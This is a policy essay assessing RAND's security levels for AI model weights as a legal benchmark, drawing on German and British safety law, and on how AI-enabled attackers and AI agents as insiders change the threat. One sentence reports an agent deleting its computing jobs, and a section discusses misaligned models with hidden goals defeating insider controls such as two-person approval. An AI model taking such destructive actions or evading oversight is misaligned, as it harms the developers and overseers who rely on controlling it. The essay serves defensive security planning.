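European law often refers to the "state of the art" instead. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses the term without defining it, as did the 2016 NIS Directive on network security, which has since been replaced. Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* describes it as the most effective methods available on the market, regardless of what a particular company can afford. Cost still matters, because both laws also require measures to be proportionate to the risk.

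Schmitz takes her interpretation from the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned nuclear reactor had challenged its licence, and a lower court thought parliament should have put more concrete safety criteria in the law. The Constitutional Court upheld the law and distinguished three ways a law can refer to technology, which the table applies to RAND's levels.

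| Wording of the law | What it requires | RAND measures that would probably qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Measures that most practitioners accept and that have stood the test of practice | Most of SL1 and SL2 |
| State of the art | The most effective measures on the market, even if few firms use them yet | Much of SL3, and SL4 measures that suppliers already sell |
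| State of science and technology | Protection that matches the latest knowledge, even if no product exists | SL5's special hardware |

A court can identify the generally accepted rules by finding out what most practitioners think, but these rules lag behind new technology. The state of the art is more current, but it is harder for a court to identify because it does not depend on general recognition. German law applied the strictest wording to reactors.

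As a measure matures, it moves from the bottom row of the table towards the top. Confidential computing was not ready for production on AI chips in 2024, although RAND thought it feasible in the near term. It becomes state of the art once a reliable version is on sale, and it becomes a generally accepted rule once most developers use it, but it stays at SL4 in the benchmark unless someone revises the benchmark.

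### Five tests for a benchmark

HSE's criteria and the German scale suggest five conditions for recognising one of RAND's lists as good practice. Experts should agree on the measures, which should suit the risk and have a record of working in practice. The list should be precise enough to apply, and someone should keep it up to date.

RAND's experts agreed most about SL1 and SL2 and least about SL4 and SL5. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. A measure can be state of the art before most practitioners accept it, so agreement is not essential. But a regulator that adopted SL4 would have to defend many of its measures without a consensus to support them.

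Ordinary companies have used most of the SL1 and SL2 measures for years. Much of SL3 is standard for defence contractors and other careful organisations, and Anthropic found its own ASL-3 measures, many of which resemble those in SL3, feasible at reasonable cost. This shows that a developer can work with such measures in place, but not that they would stop a crime syndicate.

The German cybersecurity agency, BSI, says companies can identify the state of the art from existing standards or from examples that others have successfully tested in practice. SL5 has no such example. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Governments use many of the SL4 measures, but no developer has reported running a public AI service with all of them in place.

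When judging suitability, HSE prefers measures that remove a danger or control it physically over those that rely on people following procedures. RAND's benchmarks meet this criterion better at higher levels. SL2 relies heavily on training staff, SL3 has software enforce security policies, and SL4 builds critical limits into hardware.

The measures must also match the danger that a particular model poses. A developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon has to consider terrorists, criminal groups and its own employees, and neither SL1 nor SL2 is designed to stop them. SL1 and SL2, the levels with the best evidence behind them, are therefore the least suitable for the most dangerous models. SL5 would protect such models best, but no one has put it into practice.

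A regulator could apply most of SL1 and SL2 as written, because they call for familiar products and practices. From SL3 upwards, some of RAND's suggested figures conflict, and there is no agreed way to count independent layers. Careful drafting can solve many of these problems, as the SL5 Standard has begun to show. HSE does not require figures, as long as a firm can tell clearly what the practice is and when it applies.

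None of the levels is kept up to date well enough to serve as a benchmark. RAND last revised the report in June 2024. Its SL3 list cites revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which NIST had replaced with revision 3 the month before, so an assessor has to guess which revision applies. Using outside standards can also make upkeep easier, because the organizations that publish them do some of the updating. For instance, RAND matched SL1 to SL4 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA's four stages of "zero trust", an approach that checks every request, even those from inside the network.

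TeleTrusT, a German industry association, has shown how to maintain a list of security measures. Its *State of the art* rates each measure by a standard method, publishes the completed evaluation, and offers its advice for public discussion in regular updates. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* reported a complete revision of the guide in 2025.

Official bodies do not always update their guidance quickly. HSE (2025) was reviewing guidelines for inspectors that it had published in 2001 and last changed, slightly, in 2003. General principles of workplace safety may still hold after that long, but a list of defences against hackers would be out of date.

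| Level | Expert agreement | Proof in use | Suitability for a dangerous model | Precision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Strong | Long, in ordinary companies | Poor | Mostly good | Common practice, too weak for frontier weights |
| SL2 | Strong | Long, in ordinary companies | Limited, as it does not cover insiders | Mostly good | Good practice for models whose theft would do little public harm |
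| SL3 | Fair, with disputes over details | Good for many parts, little for the whole | Good against criminals and insiders | Mixed | Best candidate, after a revision |
| SL4 | Weak | Some parts, mainly in government | Good against most state operations | Mixed | Source of individual measures |
| SL5 | Weak | None as a whole | Best | Poor without the SL5 Standard | Goal for development |

A regulator could still require parts of SL4 at new data centres and accept SL3 at older ones for a time. HSE makes a similar distinction, expecting new plants to meet current good practice but asking existing plants to upgrade only as far as is reasonably practicable. Bandwidth-limited connections, for example, are much cheaper to install while a developer is building a data centre than afterwards.

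### Objections to using the levels

RAND does not say which model needs which level, so a developer could choose a low level and claim to follow good practice. Nevo made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, which had chosen SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. But RAND designed the levels only to link security measures to likely outcomes. Similarly, a fire door's rating indicates how long the door should resist fire, and building rules determine which doors need which rating.

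IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, also has security levels, confusingly named SL1 to SL4. A plant's owner assesses the risk to each part of the plant, sets a target level for that part, and later compares the target with the level achieved. An AI developer could do the same for its training, research and public-facing systems. But developers that set their own targets have an interest in setting them low.

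In the Kalkar ruling, the court held that parliament itself had to decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision affected citizens so deeply, but could leave the details of reactor safety to the executive. Similarly, legislators could decide how dangerous a model must be before SL3 applies, and a technical body could maintain the list of measures.

Another objection is that developers may treat the minimum as a maximum. Once a regulator accepts SL3 as sufficient, a developer that does more pays for the extra security and gets no legal benefit. Suppose an extra measure costs $2 million a year and reduces the annual chance of theft from 5 to 3 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $20 million, the measure saves it an average of $400,000 a year, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it. But if the theft would cost society $1 billion, the measure saves society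 an average of $20 million a year.

HSE deals with this by treating good practice as a starting point. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance on hazardous installations, calls relevant good practice the "minimum compliance standard" and warns that for some hazards it may be insufficient or not exist. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the level to which British firms must reduce many risks. A firm has to adopt a further measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It would therefore have to adopt the measure in the example, which costs a tenth of what it saves society.

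Where a single accident could harm many people, HSE expects a firm to put good practice in place and then ask what else would reduce the risk. It also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is unlikely. This approach would suit AI developers, since nobody can estimate the chance of a state attack with much confidence. But it requires a regulator with enough expert staff to question developers that have already implemented every measure on the list.

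A developer that stops at SL3 may also fail to reach SL4 by the time it needs it. RAND generally advised companies to complete one level before investing in the next, but it advised those that expect to need several levels within a few years to start early on measures that take a long time.

A fixed list may also distract a company from its particular needs. RAND weighed this risk against the risk that a company can follow an overly flexible framework and remain insecure. It compared flexible frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, with more prescriptive ones, such as IEC 62443. RAND put its own benchmarks closer to the prescriptive end, but left the final decisions to security teams. The German Constitutional Court was more worried about rigid rules, which it thought would hold back technical progress and be a "regression at the expense of safety".

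HSE allows a firm to control a risk in its own way if it can show that the remaining risk is no greater than it would be under good practice. If a regulator applied this rule to SL3, SL3's list of measures would set how much protection is required, and a developer with an unusual system could provide it by other methods. A developer would still need its own threat model to find weaknesses that the list does not cover.

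AI companies helped write the benchmark that others now use to judge them. More than half of RAND's experts worked or had worked at such companies. Schmitz raises a similar concern about German industry associations, which can propose security standards for their own sectors. The associations have an interest in winning approval for what they already consider best practice, and outsiders may not know what criteria they used.

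Industry involvement does not disqualify a benchmark. HSE may recognise guidance that a trade federation has agreed, but only once it is satisfied that the guidance takes proper account of the risks, the costs and what is technically feasible. RAND's benchmarks have been peer reviewed but have not had this kind of assessment. A regulator could ask developers what evidence they have for each SL3 measure and which measures they already had in place before 2024. Unlike RAND, it could also have the power to require them to answer.

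### How the attacker classes have aged

In 2024, RAND described potential attackers by the people, time and money they had. AI models can now do some of the work those people would have done.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into company networks, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The criminal had the skills of an OC1 attacker and about as much time as an OC2 attacker, but did as much as a small gang. The case is weak evidence about well-defended companies, because an attacker who scans thousands of systems can pick the weakest.

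RAND's definitions allow two ways of classifying a lone criminal with a sufficiently capable AI. OC3 covers operations "comparable to" those of ten experienced professionals, so the criminal might belong there. In that case SL3 still stops what it stopped in 2024, but many more people can carry out an OC3 attack. If the classes instead refer to actual people and money, the criminal stays in OC1 or OC2, and SL1 and SL2 need stronger measures to meet their goals. Under either reading, a developer that chose SL2 in 2024 because it expected only opportunistic criminals is less safe than it planned to be.

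AI has improved faster at some parts of hacking than at others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model can exploit software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Companies using it found far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so much of the increase may have come from spending. In curl, a heavily checked data transfer tool, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

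The security company Palo Alto Networks made the more dramatic claim that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, which is at least 17 times as fast. If AI sped up an entire attack that much, one professional could do in less than two months what would otherwise take ten professionals three months. An OC3 operation would then need little more staff and time than an OC2 operation. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because finding a way in is only part of an attack.

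SL3's two independent layers are meant to stop attackers who have fewer zero-days than states do. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the AI model Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. If criminal groups get models with this ability, two layers may no longer stop them.

SL3's deadlines for critical security updates, which run from two days to a week, may also be too long. Epoch AI expects that companies would have to patch much faster if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available. They would also have more to patch. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations was 3.6 times the 2025 average.

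Amateurs have not gained all the abilities of a state. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI notes that the model completed one simulated network in three of ten attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

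States will benefit from AI too. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that attackers have struggled to gather enough experts for large-scale, sophisticated operations. If AI eases that shortage, a state that now runs a hundred OC4 operations a year could run many more. It would also keep advantages that software cannot provide, such as legal cover and agents already in place. Criminals may therefore catch up with states in hacking while remaining far behind in espionage, and RAND's single scale cannot show that difference.

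Defenders can use the same models, and companies found many of the newly recorded flaws by checking their own software. But Nevo warned that attackers may adopt new tools faster, because defenders often need to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate with others first.

### AI agents as insiders

The insiders in RAND's levels are people, but AI agents now work inside companies and government agencies too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended, can pose the same risk to a government agency as a disloyal employee, and that existing insider programmes have not adapted to this risk. AI developers face the same problem, as Anthropic found when an agent deleted its computing jobs.

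RAND assumed that an insider would have far less skill and money than a criminal group. An AI agent might have an insider's access and a professional hacker's skill, and a developer may run thousands of copies of it. The SL3 benchmark includes measures against insiders and against skilled outsiders, but RAND did not consider whether those measures would stop an insider with a professional hacker's skill.

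Some of the measures make little sense for an AI agent. It has no criminal record to check, and security training would not remove a hidden goal. The rule that a second person must approve sensitive changes may also fail if the approver is an AI. If two employees each have a 2 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of each other, the chance that both are dishonest is one in 2,500. But two copies of a model may share the same hidden fault, so if each has a 2 per cent chance of having it, the chance that both do could be as high as one in 50.

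Other measures, such as a reviewed interface that never returns the weights or a hardware limit on output, work regardless of who is trying to take the weights. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against misaligned models to overlap substantially with defences against states.

### What a revision would have to change

Two documents published in 2026 carried the old classes forward. RAND used the same five classes when it extended the levels to algorithmic insights, and the SL5 Standard still measures its main adversary in people and dollars. A revision would have to make at least these changes:

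- Define each class by what it can do, such as how many zero-days it can use at once, how quickly it can exploit a newly announced flaw, and whether it can get an agent hired. People and money could remain as dated examples.
- Score the attacks again on the assumption that attackers use current AI models. RAND marked some attacks as likely to change very rapidly, and these should come first.
- Add AI agents to the definition of insiders, and require at least one human approval wherever SL3 calls for a second person.
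- Reconsider the deadlines for updates and the number of independent layers.
- Correct the conflicting output limits and the FIPS 140-3 error, and specify which version of each outside standard applies.

Controlled trials could replace some of the guesswork in the new scores. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges to measure how much access to AI helps less skilled attackers. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show when amateurs with AI begin to perform like professionals.

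The revised benchmark would also need an owner, a version number and a rule for when to review it. An annual review could come too late if a single model can jump seven months ahead of the trend, so the owner could also start a review whenever a model passes an attack test that every earlier model had failed. A regulator that recognised SL3 as good practice would name the version it had approved, and examine each new version before requiring developers to follow it.
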